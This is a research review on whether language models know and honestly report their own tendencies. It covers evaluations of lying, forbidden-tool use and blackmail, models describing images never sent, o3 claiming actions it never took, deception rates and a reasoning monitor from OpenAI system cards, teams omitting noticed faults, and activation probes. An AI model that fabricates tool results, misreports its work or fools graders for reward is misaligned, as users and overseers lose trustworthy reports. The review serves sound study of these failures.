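Developers usually want to know how often a model will lie or break a rule. In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar tested 15 ways of predicting such behaviour, using nine evaluations and 12 models. The 12 include three frontier systems, each counted twice, once with reasoning and once without. The evaluations covered demographic bias, knowledge, giving in to pushback, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, using forbidden tools, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's rules, passing customers to human staff, and acts such as blackmail.

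Each evaluation has many conditions. In the pushback test, a condition is a school or university subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Each prediction method estimates the rate for every condition, and its score is the correlation between its estimates and the measured rates. The table gives the main methods' average scores.

| Information | Source of the prediction | Correlation with behaviour |
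|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's record on other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's record on other conditions | A separate model acting as analyst | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
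| The exact test items | Other models, about themselves | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | Their average, with no question asked | +0.53 |

Noise in the measured rates could explain the low correlations. A rate based on 20 questions would differ with another 20, so even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this limit, the noise ceiling, by simulating repeated measurements and correlating them with each other. The ceiling is the square root of that correlation, so if repeated measurements correlate at 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a score of 0.24 is 30% of the ceiling. They dropped cases where the repeated measurements correlated below 0.5. In the rest, self-prediction from the exact items typically reached 27% of the ceiling, so noise explains only a small part of the failure.

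They also checked that the models differed enough for self-knowledge to matter. If r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the noise ceiling, then

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

This share was about 0.04 for knowledge, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, and about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. Poor self-prediction about breaking those rules is therefore much stronger evidence against self-knowledge than poor self-prediction about school subjects.

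Giving models more information improved their predictions. Asking them about themselves did not help, since with the exact items, asking about AI agents in general worked about as well. Other models' averaged answers predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, but averaging gives them an advantage because it cancels some individual errors. A fairer test compares how well one model's answers fit its own behaviour with how well they fit another model's. The correlations were 0.27 for its own behaviour and 0.25 for the other model's, a self-advantage of 0.02.

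In a preliminary round, models predicted how well they and other named models would do in each subject. All five other models predicted Llama 3.3's strong and weak subjects better than Llama did, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.50, compared with 0.07 for Llama's own predictions.

The models' predictions may still contain some information specific to each model. Predictions from the exact items added a little to what the other models' behaviour already predicted (a partial correlation of 0.12), but Blandfort and Pawar caution that a careful reading of the items could produce this without any self-knowledge. The frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller models', though the data can't rule out a modest improvement.

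### A flattering answer, and checks for withholding

Models predicted better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they estimated their own rate at 15 percentage points below that of a generic agent. The difference was 9 points when they could see the exact test items. On the knowledge test, where a high score is good, models rated themselves higher than a generic agent. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main comparisons.

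The two questions seem to elicit different kinds of answer. A model often answers a question about what it would do with a policy, such as "I would not", and gives a rate of exactly zero, but it estimates a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. On the forbidden-tools test, every model answered that it would never use such a tool, and the self-reports were on average 42 points too low.

Such denials could hide accurate knowledge. Some patients admit more when the examiner asks in a conspiratorial tone, and Blandfort and Pawar tried several comparable methods on models. In a list experiment, the model reports only how many of the listed behaviours it would engage in, and only some lists include the sensitive one. The difference between the average counts estimates the rate of the sensitive behaviour without the model having to admit to it directly. On four evaluations, these estimates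 had a correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour (95% interval −0.09 to 0.10).

Promises of anonymity did not help either. When the questions used slang and included a reassurance that models do this all the time, one model gave useful answers about forbidden tools (a correlation of 0.47), but the others did not. Explaining exactly what the test measured led some models to deny the behaviour more firmly. One Gemini model had estimated that it would choose the wrong answer for extra points 75% of the time, but lowered its estimate to 0% when the question included an explanation of what that meant.

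Training that favours harmless-sounding answers probably explains why the self-reports are low. It explains less well why they fail to track which situations are riskier, because removing the pressure to deny rarely revealed better information. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that these checks can't fully separate ignorance from withholding.

The models' self-descriptions resemble the outdated self-image that StatPearls attributes to patients. They are stable, with repeated answers correlating at 0.8 to 0.95, and they persist when the models' behaviour contradicts them. Models also give lower estimates of harm for themselves than for other agents, much like the three patients in Moro's study who misjudged only their own abilities. But a patient's self-image was once an accurate description of that particular person. A model can produce a generic, flattering description from its training text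 alone, without ever having had information about itself to lose or suppress. The resemblance is therefore no reason to think that the model has hidden knowledge.

### Training a model on its own record

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for describing its own tendencies correctly, so Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach models to do it. They measured how often four models said "yes" to various families of questions, then fine-tuned each model to state its own rates. Afterward, the models predicted their answering tendencies on new families of questions much better than before.

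The training also changed those tendencies. The same weights produce a model's answers and its descriptions of them, so training that improves the descriptions can also change the answers. A fine-tuned model may then describe its earlier behaviour. This matters more when the behaviour changes more. Gemma's changed little, and its predictions fitted its old and new behaviour almost equally well. Llama's changed about five times as much, and the correlations of its predictions with its old and new behaviour differed by 0.20. A researcher who scores the predictions only against the original behaviour can't tell whether they fit the current model.

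One remedy is to update the training labels as the model's behaviour changes. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers regenerated the labels at every step so that a fixed share matched the model's current behaviour. When at least 70% matched, the model's explanations described its current behaviour more accurately than its original behaviour. When 60% or less matched, the explanations became inaccurate about both.

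Apparent gains on other tests also need a control. After fine-tuning on their own rates, four models gave better self-reports about demographic bias, but three of them had also become more typical, so the average behaviour of other models predicted them better too. Some self-specific gain remained after Blandfort and Pawar subtracted this effect, but it did not extend reliably to self-reports about knowledge or about giving in to pushback.

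### Single answers and general tendencies

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* contrasts Binder's result with Song's and calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. But the tasks differed across studies. Binder's models had to predict one short answer to one prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar's had to predict a rate across many situations.

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models that learn the first skill also gain the second. They repeated Binder's training on four models, using 30,000 questions about single responses, and measured both kinds of prediction before and after.

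| Model | Single answers predicted correctly | Correlation of self-reported rates with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting single answers, but their knowledge of their general tendencies barely changed. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes something close to its next answer while it reads the prompt, so training only has to connect that information to the report. How often a model behaves a certain way across situations depends on how its weights respond to many different prompts. No single computation contains that rate, so the model could learn it only as a separate fact about itself.

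This explanation is incomplete. When models saw the exact test items, they predicted their behaviour on each one separately, and the researchers averaged the predictions. This is much closer to Binder's task, but the self-advantage was still only 0.02, and the single-answer training did not reliably improve these predictions. The kind of behaviour probably also matters. Whether a model will hold its position against a user depends on a conversation that has not happened yet, and Binder's models had no self-advantage there either. The clearest evidence of privileged access comes from trained models predicting short, immediate answers.

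A result from the preliminary round hints that models simulate themselves even when asked about another model. Models were shown the exact knowledge questions and asked to predict a named other model's results. Their predictions fitted their own results better (0.28) than the other model's (0.21). They may have worked through the questions themselves and attributed the outcome to the other model, which would mean they used private information without recognising that it was about themselves. However, a related self-advantage on the same test did not hold up in the final data.

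Blandfort and Pawar looked only at what models wrote and did, so they could not tell whether the models lacked information about their general tendencies or contained it but did not report it. They propose training a linear probe to predict a model's behaviour rates from its activations while it answers.

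## Reports about images never shown and work never done

A model may struggle to report its general tendencies because no single computation contains them. It should be much easier to report whether a user attached an image or a command ran, since the conversation contains the answer. Yet models still describe images that were never attached and report the results of commands that never ran, often in great detail.

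### Questions about missing images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested models on Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, with the images left out. The questions cover 20 subjects, including chest X-rays, circuit diagrams, handwriting and paintings. The researchers sent each question as plain text to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with no hint that anything was missing. On average, the models described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Newer versions of a model sometimes did so more often than older ones.

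When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro answered BYR 3342, from Texas. It also reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 wrote up a chest X-ray under the usual headings and reported no abnormalities. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed structures as evidence.

GPT-5 judged the replies, and any reply that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage. A reply from general knowledge that described no image would also count, which could inflate the mirage rate. The researchers added "Answer based on the image" to questions that made sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon.

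In a separate test, they asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, again without sending any images. It often answered "normal", but more often it named a disease, with answers including heart attacks and melanoma. This probably reflects what people write about, since someone who asks about a mole is usually worried about it.

Models can also answer many questions about an image correctly without seeing it. Asadi and colleagues gave four models six standard tests of image and video understanding, with and without the pictures. Without the pictures, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, and 60% to 99% depending on the test. The table shows the accuracy of three models on three of the tests, first with images and then without. The figures without images were calculated from the researchers' counts of correct answers.

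| Model | MicroVQA (microscopy) | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% → 43.8% | 65.5% → 43.9% | 76.0% → 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% → 44.9% | 65.9% → 49.2% | 68.0% → 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% → 32.1% | 77.8% → 37.9% | 81.0% → 44.6% |

Chance explains part of the accuracy that remains without images, since a random choice among five options is right 20% of the time. The rest must come from clues in the wording, general knowledge or test questions that leaked into the training data. Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half its accuracy on these three tests. Asadi and colleagues write that every model's accuracy without images was greater than the improvement from adding them, but by their own counts this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM.

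A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that a model used the image, even when it had one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) extends the idea of a mirage to cases where a model is given an image but answers without using it. It identifies these cases by comparing the model's answers with and without the image.

GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that the image was gone and asked for its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, it was less accurate with this notice in 23 subject categories, more accurate in five and equally accurate in two. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has two ways of answering. When it behaves as if an image were present, it seems to use hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. But the researchers also asked the model to explain its choice in the version with the notice, and the notice made the prompt less like the usual form of the test.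 Gemini 3 Pro became more accurate when the prompt merely named the test, so familiarity with the format may explain some of the difference.

### How close a mirage is to Anton syndrome

The table compares patients with Anton syndrome, who deny their blindness, with models that describe missing images.

| Feature | Anton syndrome | Mirage |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing | Sight, lost through brain damage | One image, which the model could have processed |
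| False report | The patient claims to see | The model describes the image as if it were there |
| Invented detail | People and objects | Licence plates, handwriting, tumours |
| Behaviour | The patient walks into furniture | The model goes on to a diagnosis or an answer |
| Response to correction | The patient often keeps denying, and may blame poor light | GPT-5.1 answers differently when told in advance |

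Patients and models are most alike in how they invent details. Both fill a gap with something plausible and express no doubt. Their behaviour also agrees with their false reports. A blind patient who tries to walk through a wall shows no knowledge of the blindness in either actions or words, and a model that diagnoses a stroke from a missing scan shows no knowledge that the scan is missing.

The main difference is that the patient is wrong about being able to see, while the model is wrong about having received an image. A closer human equivalent would be a radiologist with normal sight who writes a report on a scan that never arrived. A missing image should also be easier for a model to detect than blindness is for the patient. An image normally reaches a model as an additional block of input, so a message without one is different before the model has interpreted anything. One theory of Anton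 syndrome holds that the damaged visual areas can no longer send information to the language areas, which then make up an answer. A model can describe a missing image without any comparable damage.

One model in the study did lack vision altogether. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On new questions it beat all the leading image models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Like a patient with Anton syndrome, the model had no sight but described images as if it could see them. Unlike such a patient, it had never had sight to lose, and the researchers had trained it to answer that way.

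Patients also tend to persist when someone confronts them. The comparison with models is incomplete on this point, because Phantom-0 scores only a model's answer to the question, and the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing before it answered, not after it had described one.

### Whether the model is only playing along

A question about "this chest X-ray" presupposes that an X-ray was provided. People often accept such presuppositions to keep a conversation going, and a model may do the same even if it registers that no image is there. Its answer would then be weak evidence about its self-knowledge.

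Some of the results fit this explanation. When Asadi and colleagues instructed models to base their statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most described missing images 90% to 100% of the time. Models detected missing images more often in consumer chat apps than through the developer interface, but this advantage largely disappeared when the prompt began with "Number of attachments: 1". That line is evidence that an image was supplied, which is some reason to answer. Gemini 3 Pro's invented diagnoses came from prompts with nearly the same line.

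OpenAI describes a similar test of its own models in the system card for GPT-5 (August 2025), a document about the model's safety tests. It removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and rated 87% of the replies from its earlier model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing content and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

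The improvement did not last. In its system card for GPT-5.2 (December 2025), OpenAI split the test by how strictly the prompt dictated the form of the answer. GPT-5.1 failed in 34% of cases under both strict and lenient instructions. GPT-5.2 failed in 88.8% under strict instructions and 54% under lenient ones. According to OpenAI, an instruction such as "Only output an integer" leaves no room to mention a missing image, and GPT-5.2 prioritized following the instruction. That accounts for much of GPT-5.2's failure rate under strict instructions, but not for its 54% failure rate under lenient ones or for GPT-5.1's failures.

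The plain questions in Phantom-0 also left models free to mention that no image had arrived. Playing along can explain why a model answers anyway, but not why it gives no hint that it is playing along. The difference between GPT-5.1's answers with and without the notice is weak evidence against this explanation, because the notice should have made little difference if the model had already detected that the image was missing. The distinction hardly matters to a user whose upload failed, since they cannot tell from a diagnosis of melanoma that the model was only playing along.

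GPT-5's 9% in OpenAI's test is much lower than the rates on Phantom-0, where GPT-5 was also tested. OpenAI's questions were all about charts, and GPT-5's training had included the same kind of problem. GPT-5 may be less likely to admit that an image is missing when the question is about another subject.

Developers' tests from 2026 show some improvement. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test of whether models invent missing inputs. According to a summary of that card, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview invented nothing on 93.8% of prompts with a missing attachment or an unfilled placeholder, compared with 91.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) instead estimates how often various kinds of deception occur in typical conversations. It also reports that on health questions, GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2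 and handled possible gaps in the information less well.

In October 2026, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reported much higher rates for 10 base models that received blank or unrelated images. Between 45% and 88% of their answers treated the image as if it were the evidence the question was about. Extra training reduced this to between 3% and 18%. These figures are not directly comparable with those for missing images, but they are harder to explain as playing along with a user who forgot an attachment, because an image did arrive and the model could have described it as blank.

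### Claims about actions

In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3 claimed to have taken actions it hadn't. OpenAI later acknowledged that o3 sometimes did this, and that it also invented past experiences and claimed to have finished tasks it hadn't.

OpenAI calls a reply deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or the actions it took. The table combines deception rates for reasoning models from OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The tests may have changed between the two cards, so small differences mean little.

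| Situation | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The browsing tool returns only errors | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| The coding task is impossible | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Typical conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

Some of these replies are not false claims about work. GPT-5.2's higher rate on coding came partly from tasks that didn't match the code it had been given. For those tasks, it tended to write the whole program from scratch, which OpenAI considers arguably benign.

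OpenAI estimated the rate in typical conversations by having another model read the reasoning each model wrote before its reply. This monitor looked for signs such as a false account of what a tool had returned, or more confidence in the reply than in the reasoning. When OpenAI tested the monitor on a set of known examples for GPT-5's system card, about 81% of the replies it flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive replies. False alarms probably make up a larger share of its flags in ordinary traffic, where deception is much rarer.

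If a model writes in its reasoning that a search failed and then presents results to the user, the correct information was available in its own text. This dissociation looks more like withholding than anosognosia. OpenAI's explanation also suggests withholding, since a model in training can earn a high reward by fooling a fallible grader, even when its reasoning expresses doubt. The rates of these false claims fell sharply in GPT-5, which OpenAI had rewarded for admitting failure on impossible tasks. That drop would be expected if earlier rewards had encouraged the false claims, but also if information about the failures had been blocked from reaching the model's reports and training restored the connection.

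Other fabrications are internally consistent. *Honesty & Hallucinations* also covers prompts that call for a tool the model doesn't have. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided inventing anything on 35.1% of them and Opus 4.6 on 26.0%, compared with 84.8% for Mythos Preview and 89.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The earlier models often wrote out a request to a database or command line, followed by a result, as if the software had run it. Mythos Preview pointed out that it lacked the tool and suggested an alternative.

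Once an invented result is in the text, the model continues from it much as it would from a real one. This is a little like what happened when the patients tried to raise a paralysed arm and then reported that a motionless rubber hand had moved. In both cases, the expected result seems to replace the missing feedback. But the patients overlooked evidence in front of them, whereas the model generates false evidence and then uses it as input.

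### Faults noted in private and missing from the report

Developers increasingly divide a large request among several copies of a model and merge their work into one report. In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, the psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui tested whether such a team can find contradictions between distant parts of a document. He planted four contradictions in each of four documents: an investment prospectus, a software licence agreement, and specifications for a clinical platform and a cloud system. For instance, one section of the licence agreement sent all disputes to arbitration, while another sent termination disputes to a Tokyo court. Either one copy reviewed the whole document, or five copies each reviewed different sections and their reviews were combined into one report.

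Nine of the ten model versions found between 62% and 79% of the contradictions when alone. In teams of five, no version found more than about 26%. Fukui then discovered that the section labels given to the copies had not matched the documents. In a corrected run with Claude Opus 4.7 and two of the documents, a single copy found 87.5% of the contradictions and teams of five found 15.0%.

Most of this drop reflects missing information rather than a dissociation between the information the team has and what it reports. A copy that sees only one side of a contradiction cannot detect it. The scoring may also have exaggerated the drop, because the judge read only the first 8,000 characters of each report and would have missed more findings if the combined reports were longer.

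Fukui also used signal detection theory to compare reports on faulty documents with reports on clean ones. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.7 with reasoning, the share of contradictions that teams missed fell from 94.4% to 73.8%, while false alarms on clean documents rose from 1.0% to 9.4%. Sensitivity stayed low (d′ between 0.12 and 0.66) and did not rise steadily with each version. The newer models therefore seem to have improved mainly by reporting faults on less evidence. Fukui links this to stronger alignment training, but successive versions differ in many other ways.

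At two points in every run, Fukui questioned each copy privately. One Opus 4.7 team reviewed the licence agreement and flagged none of its four contradictions. Yet one copy had written privately that the contract was "mutual on the surface and ran one direction underneath", a pattern visible only when several sections were side by side. In its closing messages, the team admired the contract's craftsmanship and worried about fairness to Emma, an absent colleague. A Grok 4 team also flagged none, though Grok had found two when working alone. That team spent its closing discussion on relations within the group and never brought up the contradictions.

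Fukui chose the term anosodiaphoria because these two runs differed. Grok's team did not attend to the faults, but Opus seemed to have noticed them and treated them as unimportant, like a patient who admits a paralysis without minding it. Fukui rejected sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as an explanation because the omission pleased nobody. Anosodiaphoria here describes the behaviour and implies nothing about its mechanism or whether the model has feelings.

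The evidence that Opus recognised the faults is weaker than Fukui suggests. Opus's private notes describe a contract that favours one side, not one whose clauses contradict each other. A reviewer could see that every clause helps the same party without noticing that two of them send the same dispute to different places. The notes and the report may therefore concern different faults.

Even if the notes describe the planted faults, the right term depends on who knew about them. The notes came from individual copies, through a channel separate from their work. If whoever compiled the report never saw this information, the case is closer to Schacter's broken link, in which the system that reports lacks information that another system has. If the same copy recognised a fault and then approved the document, anosodiaphoria fits better. The experiment doesn't separate these cases cleanly. Fukui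 writes that no copy knew about the others, but the copies discuss the group and its absent member in the transcripts, so some information must have passed between them. The private notes are also answers to questions, so they are a second explicit report in a different setting rather than an implicit measure.

It is also unclear how often this happens. Fukui asked an AI judge to identify reports that gave false reassurance about a fault they had missed. Under three versions of the instructions, only 17% to 50% of the reports it flagged were real cases according to a hand-coded reference set. A search for reassuring words also failed, because "resolved" appeared both in sentences that raised a fault and in sentences that dismissed one. The judge that counted contradictions had an answer key, but a report's text alone doesn't show whether its reassurance is false. That depends on which faults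 the report missed and what a competent reviewer would have flagged. Fukui therefore gives no rate and relies on example runs, two of which show the indifferent pattern.

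## Signals inside the model that its report leaves out

The private notes in Fukui's experiment were still answers to questions. Researchers can instead examine a model's activations. If these contain information about a failure that the model doesn't mention, the false report is more likely to come from a blocked signal. Researchers often find such information, but it is harder to show that the model uses it, or that it is about the model rather than the question.

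### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations predict that its answer will be wrong. The model first answers several thousand questions, and the researcher marks each answer right or wrong. For each answer, the researcher also saves the activations at one fixed place, such as the last token before the answer, in one of the model's layers (the successive stages of its computation). These activations are a long list of numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

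p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, until p tends to be high for right answers and low for wrong ones. If h had only two numbers, 2 and 1, with weights of 1 and −0.5 and a constant of −0.5, the total would be 1, which the probe would convert to a 73% chance that the answer is right. The researcher chooses the best layer on a second set of questions, then scores the probe on a third set that wasn't used to train it or to choose the layer.

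A probe has thousands of activation values to draw on, so it can predict correctness for reasons unrelated to self-assessment. A classifier that sees only the text provides a baseline for how much an outsider could have predicted. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes two ways of scoring a correctness probe. When scored across questions, the probe can succeed by recognising hard ones. Scoring within a question removes that advantage, because the probe has to rank a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question. Early in the models' reasoning, activations added little across questions once the researchers had accounted for difficulty, but they still helped to separate two answers to the same question.

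Even a probe that passes these tests shows only that the model's activations contain the information. The probe's weights are not part of the model, which may have no component that combines its activations in the same way. Similarly, a doctor can detect a disease in a patient's blood without the patient knowing about it.

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, found a signal of this sort without a probe. They trained a small model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, with no later training as an assistant, and measured its perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. Perplexity was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones, and 4.24 times as high when a real figure did something fictional, such as the poet Su Shi presenting the art of flying. Yet the model expressed doubt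 less often on unfamiliar questions (3.5%) than on familiar ones (8.3%). Officials in the old texts often say "This foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer, and the model seems to have learned the phrase along with the context in which it is used.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has knowledge it doesn't express. But a model can assign a low probability to an odd combination of names and actions just because such text is unusual, without representing that the event never happened.

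### Correctness probes and stated confidence

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' stated confidence in their answers with a probe's estimates for the same answers. Two models that reason before answering, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, each answered 1,000 questions from each of four factual tests, ten times per question, and stated their confidence. The probe read the activations between the reasoning and the answer, and was trained only on questions from one of the tests, TriviaQA. The table gives Qwen's expected calibration error, where lower is better.

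| Test | Answers correct | Error of stated confidence | Error of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

These gaps may overstate the probe's advantage, because the probe was trained to fit actual success rates, and a wrong scale alone can produce a large calibration error. The AUROC is more informative because it ignores scale. On EntityQuestions it was 0.913 for the probe and 0.812 for stated confidence, so the activations contained information about failure that the stated numbers lacked. The comparison is slightly uneven because Qwen gave no usable confidence score for about 10% of its answers on that test.

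Most of this information concerns the question, so the probe can tell when a question is one Qwen often gets wrong, but it is much worse at detecting that a particular answer is a mistake. When Qwen had given both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC for telling them apart was only 0.650, no better than counting how often Qwen gave each answer. In one example, Qwen named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, in 1990, with a confidence of 85%. The right answer was Glasgow, but the probe still gave York a 66.5% chance of being right.

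In other models, the report leaves out less. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. Its stated confidence separated right forecasts from wrong ones as well as a probe did (an AUROC of 0.758 against 0.756), but it was too high, and forecasts at 93% confidence came true 70% of the time. This looks like a misplaced reporting threshold rather than missing information. In GLM-4.5-Air, a model without that special training, the probe did better (0.783 against 0.691), and it kept its advantage after the researchers removed cases where the model had already written a probability in its reasoning. In the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage that remained after the same check was too small to distinguish from chance. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports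 that probes beat stated confidence by 0.09 to 0.15 in AUROC on factual recall and logical reasoning.

The signal that predicts a model's accuracy may be separate from the one behind its stated confidence. Miao and Ungar (*Not One Belief*, 2026) found that the direction a probe uses to predict accuracy is nearly at right angles to the direction behind stated confidence. Changing one would then barely affect the other.

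Sarfati and colleagues also looked for influences that the model's written reasoning leaves out. They removed news articles from the forecasting model's prompt one at a time. In 460 cases this moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of them the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of those 107 cases. Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector, which is too strong, because the model reported its new forecast but left out the reason for the change.

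### Words on the tip of the tongue

A person with a word on the tip of their tongue can't produce it but knows they would recognise it. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have a similar state and can report it. They gave six models 2,406 definitions in English and Chinese and counted a word as a failure if the model didn't produce it in 21 attempts. They then offered four options in four different orders and counted the word as recognised if the model chose it in at least three of them.

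When models failed to produce an English word from its definition, cases where they recognised the word in a multiple-choice test outnumbered cases where they didn't by 11.2 to 1, counting only clear results. A model can pass such a test by inference, so the researchers also gave it the word's first letter. Models then produced 61.6% of the missing English words, compared with 11.2% when they tried again without a hint and 4.8% when the letter was wrong. One Qwen model answered "isolationism" 21 times when the definition called for "unilateralism", but got the word right in all 20 attempts when told that it began with "u".

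After rejecting the Qwen model's wrong answer, the researchers let it give another word, report a tip-of-the-tongue state or say that it didn't know. It said it didn't know. This is closer to blindsight than to anosognosia, because the model denied having information that it partly had.

To find out whether such reports track recognition, Xia and colleagues used an odds ratio. The odds of a report are the share of failures with a report divided by the share without one, and the ratio compares these odds for recognised and unrecognised words:

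Odds ratio = odds for recognised words / odds for unrecognised words

Across four models and two languages combined, the odds of a model reporting a tip-of-the-tongue state were 1.06 times as high for words it recognised as for words it didn't, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.50. A ratio of 1 would mean that the report contains no information about recognition, and no single model differed reliably from 1 in either language. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the four, reported the state for 78% of the English words it recognised. At a ratio of 1.06, it would have reported it for about 77% of those it didn't recognise. A modest relationship remains possible, partly because there were few unrecognised words. Llama-3.1-70B had only 24 in English, against 187 recognised ones.

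Models' reports of a tip-of-the-tongue state depended much more on how the researchers asked than on recognition. In a fresh conversation, Llama-70B reported this state for only ten of the 1,503 English words. Across 14 models, the number of such reports ranged from four to 1,468, while the number of recognised failures varied only fourfold. The reports seem to reflect how each model tends to answer more than its state.

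Xia and colleagues also looked for signals of failure inside the models. A probe on activations from before the answer predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.72, while a model's own rating from 0 to 100 of whether it would recognise the word reached at most 0.59. The activations therefore seem to hold some information that the report leaves out, though most of what the probe detected was how hard the word is for language models in general. The average failure rate of the other five models on the same word predicted failure better than any probe, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93.

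No internal signal reliably separated recognised from unrecognised failures. Some probes seemed to, with an AUROC of up to 0.71, but only when the researchers chose the layer using the same data they used for scoring. The models could produce many of the missing words with a little help, but there is no good evidence that they contained a signal of this ability.

### Mirages when an image is present

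*Mirage Probes* tested whether activations show when a model is ignoring an image it was given, using two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. The researchers labelled a model's answer with the image a mirage if it agreed with the answer the model gave without the image and used similar words. They labelled it genuine if the model, when not given the image, said it couldn't answer. These labels are approximate, since a model can use the image and still reach the answer it would have guessed.

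To keep a probe from relying on the topic of a question, the researchers had another model reword each question four times. They looked for questions where one wording led to a mirage and another didn't, although the image and the meaning were the same. The table compares linear probes trained on these pairs with a classifier given only the text of the answers. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Test | Ovis: probe | Ovis: text only | Qwen: probe | Qwen: text only |
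|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 75.0% | 61.9% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 65.0% | 57.7% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 68.0% | 66.7% | 57.2% | 45.5% |

On matched pairs, the probes beat the text classifier every time, but twice by three points or less. On the full set of examples, the text classifier beat Qwen's linear probes on all three tests. Another kind of probe, which used the difference between activations with and without the image, reached 97.4% for Ovis and 96.0% for Qwen on radiology. The labels came from the same comparison, which makes these scores less impressive. If removing the image barely changes the activations, the answer will probably stay the same too.

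The researchers suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the text. In the other, it builds false visual content internally and answers from that, which would be closer to Anton syndrome. Radiology questions offer few textual clues, so the second kind might explain why the probes did best there. The researchers present this as a hypothesis because they didn't alter any activations to test it. Their probes also can't show whether a model registers that an image is missing, because all the mirages they had to detect were answers to questions that came with an image.

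### Changing the signal to see whether the report follows

Changing a model's activations can show whether it uses a signal. Steering adds a pattern to the activations, patching copies activations from one run into another, and ablation replaces activations with an average, which removes the differences between cases.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, applied all three to Gemma 3 27B as it rated its confidence in answers to trivia questions. They tested whether Gemma assesses an answer only when it has to give a rating, or does so earlier and retrieves the result. Steering at the line break just after the answer changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering where the rating begins worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token after the line break had no effect.

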